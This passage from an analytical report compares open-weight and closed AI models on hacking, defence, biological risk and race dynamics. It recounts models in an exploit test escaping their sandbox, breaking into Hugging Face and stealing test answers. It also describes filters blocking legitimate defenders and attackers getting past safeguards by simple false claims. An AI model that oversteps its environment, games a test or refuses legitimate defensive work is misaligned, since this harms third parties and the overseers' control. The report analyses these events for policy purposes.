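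Zero Energy therefore shows a larger difference between the leading open-weight and closed models than the gap in months does. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from June on the easier ranges, but it never succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra always did.

### Why the gap depends on the test

Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag than AISI does. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests in mid-October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro was available, and that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability during 2026, so open models appear to trail somewhat further in hacking than in other work.

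An average like this combines skills where the gap is very different, such as finding a flaw in a program and turning that flaw into a working attack. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, it trailed both models by more than 20 points.

Part of the explanation is that CyberGym is now too easy to show differences between the best models. It contains 1,507 old flaws, and a model passes if it can use a description of the flaw to make the program crash. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to use and suspected that the best models were already close to the highest achievable score. When the best models reach that limit, a weaker model can catch up on the test while remaining well behind in ability. Models still have room to improve on ExploitBench, so it is a better measure of the gap.

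But the gap may be smaller in finding flaws. Epoch AI cites the security start-up AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that the small models were equally good at finding flaws, though it suggests that the leading closed models had a bigger advantage in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

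Individual models also have uneven skills. In CAISI's earlier tests, gpt-oss beat Claude Opus 4 by 49.5 to 46.9 on Cybench's competition challenges but lost by 42.2 to 66.7 on CVE-Bench's web flaws. Matching the two models by date would therefore give no gap on Cybench and a large one on CVE-Bench.

Distillation might explain some of this unevenness, if Kimi K3 learned from an Anthropic model whose filters blocked the most advanced hacking, as The Decoder suggests. The evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so they measured abilities that a company copying those models' public answers would rarely have seen. Kimi K3's strong general results and weak exploitation fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as a lack of dedicated security training.

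Not all open models lag further in hacking than in other abilities, so open models in general do not seem to inherit this weakness. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind in overall ability but only four months behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on a widely used index of general ability, yet GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench. Whatever Kimi K3 learned from other models, a developer that deliberately trains a model for security work can make it much better at hacking than another model with the same general ability.

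When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the model was about two months behind in general ability and about five months behind on AISI's ranges. The distillation theory would predict the larger lag on the ranges, but Moonshot had also removed attack material from the model's training, which would have the same effect. We can't separate the two causes without Moonshot's training records.

An attacker can use a different open model for each part of an attack, perhaps GLM-5.3 to write an exploit and Kimi K3.1 Pro to move through a network. For each skill, the most relevant gap is therefore between the best closed model and the best open model at that skill. Averaging the scores of the leading open models, or relying on a low score from one of them, will make attackers look weaker than they are.

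### A period for preparation

Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders can see in advance which hacking abilities will later be available without a closed developer's controls. AISI calls this lag a window in which defenders can act.

This period has already begun for the ability to break into Zero Energy. By 23 October, GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If open models take at most seven months to catch up, one should be able to break into a network like Zero Energy by about late May 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. The May date could easily be wrong by months, because it assumes that past gaps will continue and because a single developer's training choices can greatly change an open model's hacking ability.

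Defenders also have less useful time than the full gap. Few organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, so most had to wait for others to find flaws and release fixes. A company that needs a year to replace an old system cannot finish in five months. The gap also protects people only to the extent that closed developers' safeguards keep attackers from using the stronger models.

### Why a steady gap can mean rising danger

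The gap measures how far open models are behind closed ones, but potential victims' risk depends on what attackers can do against their defences. If open and closed models improve at the same speed, the gap stays the same while attackers become more capable.

On CAISI's scale for comparing models, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 9% chance of breaking into some system has odds of about one to ten, so a 400-point gain would raise its chance to 50%. If the leading closed and open models both gained 400 points over the same period, the gap between them would not change, but attackers would succeed against that system more than five times as often.

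In June 2026, the best open-weight model typically got about a third of the way through The Last Ones, a poorly defended network with a planted attack route. An open-weight model that became available in November could sometimes take over a network with antivirus and better login security. AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" over that time.

A shrinking gap would not necessarily be worse. If closed models stopped improving at hacking, open models would catch up, but defenders could then prepare for a fixed level of ability. The worst combination is a short gap and rapid progress at the frontier, because each new level of ability reaches the public before defenders have finished responding to the last one.

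### What the ranges leave out

None of these ranges had people defending the network. The Last Ones also lacked defensive software and had no penalty for setting off alarms, while Doing Life and Zero Energy were better protected. In a real company, someone might notice strange activity, disconnect a machine and change the passwords, which could stop an attack that would have succeeded on a range.

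Even a small chance of detection adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, only about 19% of attacks would finish undetected, even if the model never made a technical mistake. An intruder on a real network also cannot start over ten times, since the first failed attempt may warn the defenders. Models would therefore likely succeed less often on a well-monitored network than they do on ranges, although nobody can say how much less without testing them against defenders.

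The ranges are more realistic as tests of attacks on small organisations with no security team. A criminal who will accept any victim can also tolerate a low success rate, because he loses little by failing against one company and can try thousands of others. The results may even understate the danger to these organisations, because AISI ran the models without human help, and a skilled person could step in when the model got stuck.

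On The Last Ones, the model also starts with a foothold inside the network. An outside attacker would first have to get in, for example by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, and a high score on that range is weak evidence of how well a model can do this. No range can measure how many people would use a model for crime, so a success rate on a range is not an estimate of how many attacks will follow a release.

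AISI says Kimi K3.1 Pro's results do not necessarily show that it could compromise a well-defended network. A range with a working security team would test this directly. It might also change the measured gap between open and closed models, because staying hidden is a separate skill, and no published results compare them on it against such a team.

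## Does open access help defenders more than attackers?

In software, open-weight models help both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends largely on how soon fixes reach vulnerable machines. In biology, defenders probably gain less, because vaccines and other physical defences take a long time to make and distribute. Hackers have used both open-weight and closed models in real attacks, but the public record is too patchy to show which kind has done more harm.

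### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of defenders relying on an open-weight model began with an attack by closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July break-in at the company, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. A malicious dataset let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines, steal credentials and move through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack, and at first nobody knew whose system it was.

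Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They tried leading closed models first, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

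Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in with stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took them from a live database.

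Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent a model from doing harm during development, when the developer may turn off its filters for its own tests. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. But the breach is not evidence that publishing those models would have been safer, since anyone could then have deliberately run them without safeguards.

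### What defenders gain from holding the weights

The breach gave critics of restrictions on closed models a strong example. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argued that these restrictions may make people less safe, and complained that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the attack. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, but advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

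Suppliers can also lose the ability to offer a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the US government effectively kept Anthropic's Fable off the market for most of June 2026 over security concerns. A security team that depended on Fable would have had to find a replacement, while a team with a downloaded model could have kept working. Moonshot argues more broadly in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Open weights also help outside researchers. Wei and colleagues could retrain Evo 2 and examine its internal workings only because its developers had published the weights.

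Closed developers can provide some of these benefits to selected users. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work, and Anthropic has a similar programme. In principle, vetting can give defenders a better model than attackers can get, which a public release cannot do. But these programmes help only defenders who apply and qualify, and they still have to send their data to the developer. Defenders also may not always need the best model. GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but good enough to reconstruct what OpenAI's models had done.

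The value of keeping weights private depends heavily on how well a closed model's safeguards distinguish between users. If they stop attackers and let defenders through, private weights favour defence. At Hugging Face, the safeguards blocked the defenders. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that safeguards also often fail to block attackers. It studied logs left behind by attackers who used hosted AI tools, and found that most of these attackers had got the models to cooperate by simple means, such as claiming to own the target. If this is typical, publishing a similar model gives attackers less new help than it first appears to.

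### Why attackers may still gain more

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect every exposed system. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If the company uses AI to halve the risk for each system, that chance falls only to 63%. Cutting the risk for each system by 90% would lower it to 18%.

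Attackers also benefit from the delay between a fix coming out and users installing it. In another invented example, attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, so a company that installs fixes within 20 days is safe. If a model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the company is exposed for up to 19 days, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before. This is a practical concern because GLM-5.3 has built attacks on Firefox from published fixes.

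Some users take far longer than 20 days. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker's AI agent looking for outdated copies of n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The agent checked about 40 addresses, most of which did not respond, and found three copies with flaws that n8n had already fixed. Organisations that run such copies, with nobody watching for updates, are also the least likely to download an open-weight model and use it to search their own systems for flaws. They depend on software makers and hosting companies to do it for them.

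Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software maker has its own source code and can find and fix many flaws before release. Once everyone has installed a fix, the flaw is useless to attackers. Brockman wants defenders to be able to use ten times as much computing power as attackers, and large software companies could probably manage this for their most important products. In the long run, better models could make well-maintained software much harder to attack. The danger is greatest just after a new level of ability becomes public, when attackers can use it immediately and most defenders are still catching up.

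### Which models attackers have used

Closed developers have published the most detailed records of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the ratings measure how worrying the activity was, whether or not an attack succeeded.

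Other cases come from security companies, including investigations by Unit 42 and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts an attack that the Israeli firm Dream investigated, and Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports findings from the Taiwanese firm TeamT5.

| Case | Model | What happened | Source |
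|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Claude (closed) | An AI agent ran most stages of attacks that compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries | Guru and colleagues |
| Criminals' planned mass attack, disclosed in May 2026 | Unidentified, probably not Gemini | Google found a working attack on an unknown flaw, probably made with AI, and may have prevented its use | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
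| PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones | Gemini (closed) | The malware sent Gemini a description of the screen and got back instructions on where to tap | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Attempts on more than 460 targets, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's own servers | The AI agent's attacks failed, but the hacker stole data from three organisations by hand | Unit 42 |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Unidentified | Up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took over 2,500 personnel records | Lee |
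| Chinese state-linked groups, disclosed in August 2026 | DeepSeek and other open models, some unidentified | The groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting AI | Bloomberg |

Counting the cases in this table would not show which kind of model attackers prefer. The developer of a closed model can publish the misuse it detects, but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer. Lee adds that the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, even though they could see some of it on their own servers. Closed models would probably account for most publicly reported cases even if attackers used open models just as often.

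An attack that uses an open-weight model also doesn't necessarily depend on the weights being public. The hacker in Unit 42's case sent his requests to DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek could have refused them or closed his account. OpenAI did both when he tried its models. Unit 42 thinks these controls probably led him to choose the most permissive model available. His case is better evidence about the effects of a provider's weak safeguards than about the effects of publishing weights. It also shows that one company's safeguards achieve less when an attacker can switch to another company's more permissive model.

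Some attackers combine tools from several companies. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes attackers who used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan attacks and write scripts, and Claude Code to run commands and build phishing sites. Claude Code is an agent program that can use other companies' models, so it is unclear how much a Claude model contributed.

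The strongest claim about open models is TeamT5's finding that attacks more than doubled, but the groups behind them might have expanded for other reasons at the same time. Skill also still matters a great deal. Talos found that experienced hackers got impressive results from AI, while beginners produced tools of limited use. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant said that many of the AI-made attacks researchers had found were not very good. He also said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards.

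Attacks with closed models may be a good guide to what people will soon do with open ones. Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let the models find weaknesses and write the attack code. The article argues that Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine, could now do the same. That is plausible for routine attacks, given how quickly open models have followed closed ones.

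### Defence in biology is slower

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei disputed the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. As an example of defence, he cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

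AI can speed up vaccine design, but it can do less about clinical trials, factories and delivery. Design was already among the quickest steps in making Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, but at the end of 2021 most people in low-income countries had still not had a single dose. Tests, masks and isolation can slow an outbreak sooner, though they greatly disrupt daily life.

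The claim that an attack could be quick is less certain. Amodei was writing about what sufficiently capable models might do, but in the large laboratory trial, few beginners finished the core tasks, with or without a model. Those tasks covered only part of making a weapon, and participants did not have to obtain restricted materials or avoid the police. However, the trial did not test newer models or experts.

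A low success rate is also less comforting for a disease that spreads from person to person, because one success could be enough. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. The real chance per attempt is probably much lower, but the risk still depends heavily on how many people would try, which is very hard to estimate.

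Open weights also matter less to defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, so a vetting programme could not easily reach all cybersecurity defenders. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are fewer and easier to identify, so developers of closed models could give them special access. Some researchers, particularly in poorer countries, might still not get it.

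### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who could not get a sample of a dangerous virus might try to build it from synthetic DNA, which researchers usually order from specialist companies. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening can stop a buyer whether the advice came from an open-weight model, a closed model or a textbook. Governments can also strengthen screening before an outbreak, whereas vaccine developers usually need to know which pathogen they are fighting.

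The main weakness of screening DNA orders is that a buyer needs only one supplier that does not check. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on site, so screening has to cover those too. Screening works by recognising known threats, which makes it less reliable against new sequences designed with AI. It is therefore most useful against beginners trying to copy a known virus, and less useful against experts creating something new. It offers no protection against someone who already has a natural sample.

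### Greenblatt's estimate of the costs and benefits

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to weigh deaths from misuse of open models against their value for safety research. He considered open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. He estimated that such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models had this ability and their safeguards worked well.

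Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the death toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million and guessed that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or pandemics deadlier than Covid-19. He valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights would be as large.

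He still concluded that publishing would probably do more good than harm, because he was much more worried about later AI systems. He put the chance that AI would take control from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights allow more safety research outside the AI companies, which might help prevent such a takeover. Open models might also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

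Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion. On those figures, a year of open access would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the later death toll by one part in 16,000. If it instead increased the later toll by that fraction, for instance by helping more groups build dangerous systems, it would double the harm. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open models make a takeover slightly less or slightly more likely.

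Greenblatt's comparison of benefits and harms is the weakest part of his argument. He accepts that open models help outsiders improve AI's general abilities, which he considers probably harmful. He thinks the benefits are larger but does not fully justify that view. His estimate of deaths depends on a guess about how many reasonably competent people would attempt a biological attack. He also assumes that closed models have strong safeguards, and if attackers could get past those, publishing the weights would add fewer deaths. He notes that the benefits of open models would be substantially smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, which would avoid most of the danger of a public release.

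Greenblatt did not recommend publishing such models, and thought that doing so without an impartial body's approval would be an aggressive act. But he advised people whose main concern is an AI takeover not to campaign against publication. He wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third. He also wanted them to lobby for better DNA screening, which he thought could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability. He expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. He thought the case against it would also be stronger once models could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

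## What do models of technology races predict about safety?

Open releases could also make developers less careful by narrowing the gap between rivals. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with mathematical models in which developers trade safety against speed. The best-known early model predicts that developers take fewer precautions when the leader is less far ahead. In later models, firms may hold back if a disaster would ruin all of them, and complete openness could even slow a race. Researchers mostly choose the models' numbers themselves, so the models are better evidence about which features of a race matter than about how dangerous AI development is.

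### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

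A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions, the follower can win by taking fewer. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. That is also the follower's chance of success, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. The follower stays behind as long as

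*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead, Δ, is larger than *e*. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

### What an open release does to the lead

An open release shrinks the lead if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. The table shows what happens in this model when a release halves the lead and *e* stays at 0.5.

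| Lead before and after | Leader's safety before and after | Chance of disaster before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.1 | 0.4, then 0.2 | 60%, then 80% |
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 1, then 0.6 | 0%, then 40% |
| 1.2, then 0.6 | 1, then 1 | 0%, then 0% |

A leader that is far enough ahead can lose half its lead without cutting any precautions. An open release also has no effect on the leader's precautions if it helps only teams behind the runner-up, because those precautions depend only on the leader's lead over the runner-up. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so the closest rival to a leading closed developer is probably another closed developer. An open release would therefore change the leader's precautions only if it helped that rival or made its publisher the new runner-up.

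### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
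| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. The top team's average lead over the second is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because cutting corners is attractive to a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind. The paper calls this knowledge an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off without it.

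More teams can reduce the risk in one case, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### When shared danger slows a race

In the original model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what happens next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at any time after seeing each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing",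 which means advancing no faster than safety research.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's progress. In the simplest version of the model, disaster occurs at a constant rate whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on that rate.

| Disaster rate | What the firms do | With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race; they cannot sustain a permanent slowdown | Below 0.5 |
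| Between the two limits | Either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Can pace, but would not both race whatever happened | Above 1 |

High risk stops the all-out race because a leader gains from slowing down even if its rival never does, since a short period without danger is worth more to it than the part of the lead it gives up. At intermediate risk, slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival responds by slowing down too. Faster safety research also helps by lowering the two limits on the disaster rate. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a disaster rate of 0.3, which previously guaranteed a race, now rules out a permanent one.

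This result is more hopeful than the 2013 one, but it has limits. If capability is already far ahead of safety research, the leader would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. The firms must also expect the disaster to hurt them. That is plausible if they lose control of an AI system, but much less so for misuse. A criminal who uses one company's model to attack hospitals does terrible harm without ending every AI company's profits, so such danger gives developers less reason to slow down. An engineered pandemic would come closer to a shared disaster, though most of its victims would still be outside the industry.

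Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can race in secret while its rival paces. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that cheats for six months before anyone notices builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, a long enough delay in detection makes pacing impossible to sustain, so they suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

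The two models' predictions differ because information has different uses in them. In the 2013 model, a team can use it only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is holding back. Real developers watch each other and change their plans, so the newer model is more realistic in this respect. Still, a firm that learns its lead is tiny may skimp on safety, as the older model predicts, particularly if it doesn't expect its rival to cooperate.

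### Does the number of competitors matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

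When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan examines a similar puzzle about governments in *The Suicide Region*. Standard investment theory predicts that governments would wait when uncertainty is extreme, but the United States and China are speeding up.

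*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of these economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of developers. It assumes that every developer ends up with a product and that the least careful one determines the chance of catastrophe for all. If developers value winning much less than they fear catastrophe, the benefit of being slightly more reckless is roughly proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Two is the worst number because a small advantage is most likely to decide the winner when there is only one rival. A single developer would be safer than two or more. With competing developers, it is also always possible that all of them are as reckless as they can be, because when the others are, one developer's caution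 reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

In both Polborn's model and the 2013 model with public capabilities, one strong new rival can reduce safety more than several weak ones. An open release that lets one rival catch up with a comfortable leader is therefore more worrying than one that lets dozens of small companies sell similar chatbots. These results don't settle whether it is dangerous for many companies to publish open models.

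### How much of the danger comes from wanting to win?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons why companies go too fast. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that each company ignores the part of the danger that falls on its rivals.

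The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Going slower gives safety research more time. The table shows what happens when each cause of racing is removed, and when a common rule sets the best pace for the three companies together.

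| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan attributes the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to two causes: the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, which means that each company counts only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference, while removing it after the externality eliminates only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much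 weight relative to that danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

These sizes are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would choose to spend 50% on capability research, it is no surprise that the contest turns out to be powerful. If the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

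The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If one company alone slows to the common-rule level, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of the one the common rule achieves. UChicago Harris reported a more optimistic result from the AGI model, in which rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

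In the model, when companies devote more of their computing to safety, they also race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. If every company raises safety's share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

### Why complete openness differs from an open release

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. The companies then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No company can get ahead, so there is no race to win, and each company's research moves all of them forward, so none can ignore the danger its research adds.

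The 2013 model reaches a different result, with no precautions when the lead is zero, because equally capable teams can still win by cutting corners. In Gan's ideal case, a company gains nothing by cutting corners because its rivals immediately share the result. Partial openness may therefore make a race closer, even though complete openness would end it.

Publishing weights falls far short of complete openness. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code private and publish a model only after finishing it, which gives them a head start. Gan notes that delays and private research would bring back some of the incentive to race. His model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI and leaves out the harm that attackers could do with everything the companies published. Bostrom, who co-developed the 2013 model, wrote in a separate paper that sharing safety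 methods was plausibly good in both the short and the long term, but that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten competition.

*The IAEA Solution* analyses a deal in which the leader selectively shares discoveries and the follower agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. Weights that anyone can download give the follower no reason to make such a deal, because it can get them without promising anything.

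### An experiment with human players

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a simplified race. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant represented a company competing against one other person. In every round, both chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up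 to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. The last column shows their expected earnings if both always chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected points if both always chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
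| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, but the difference was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Their behaviour was reasonable, since at that level of risk two people who always played Unsafe earned slightly more than two who always played Safe. But even at 90%, where people could lose nearly everything by choosing Unsafe, they still chose it more than half the time.

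The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so people who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of a lead reversed. The researchers had not planned any of these comparisons in advance.

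The experiment also cannot show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every participant had a competitor. Participants' risks endangered only themselves, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people. The experiment's best-supported conclusion is that recklessness can spread between competitors, which fits the 2013 model, where teams cut their precautions in response to each other.

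### Three doubtful assumptions

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a team down. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only *k* units, a team's score becomes *c* − *ks*, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(*ke*). Halving *k* therefore exactly offsets halving the lead, Δ. Some precautions already slow development very little, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they filtered training data. Others, such as an extra month of testing, delay a team by the full time they take.

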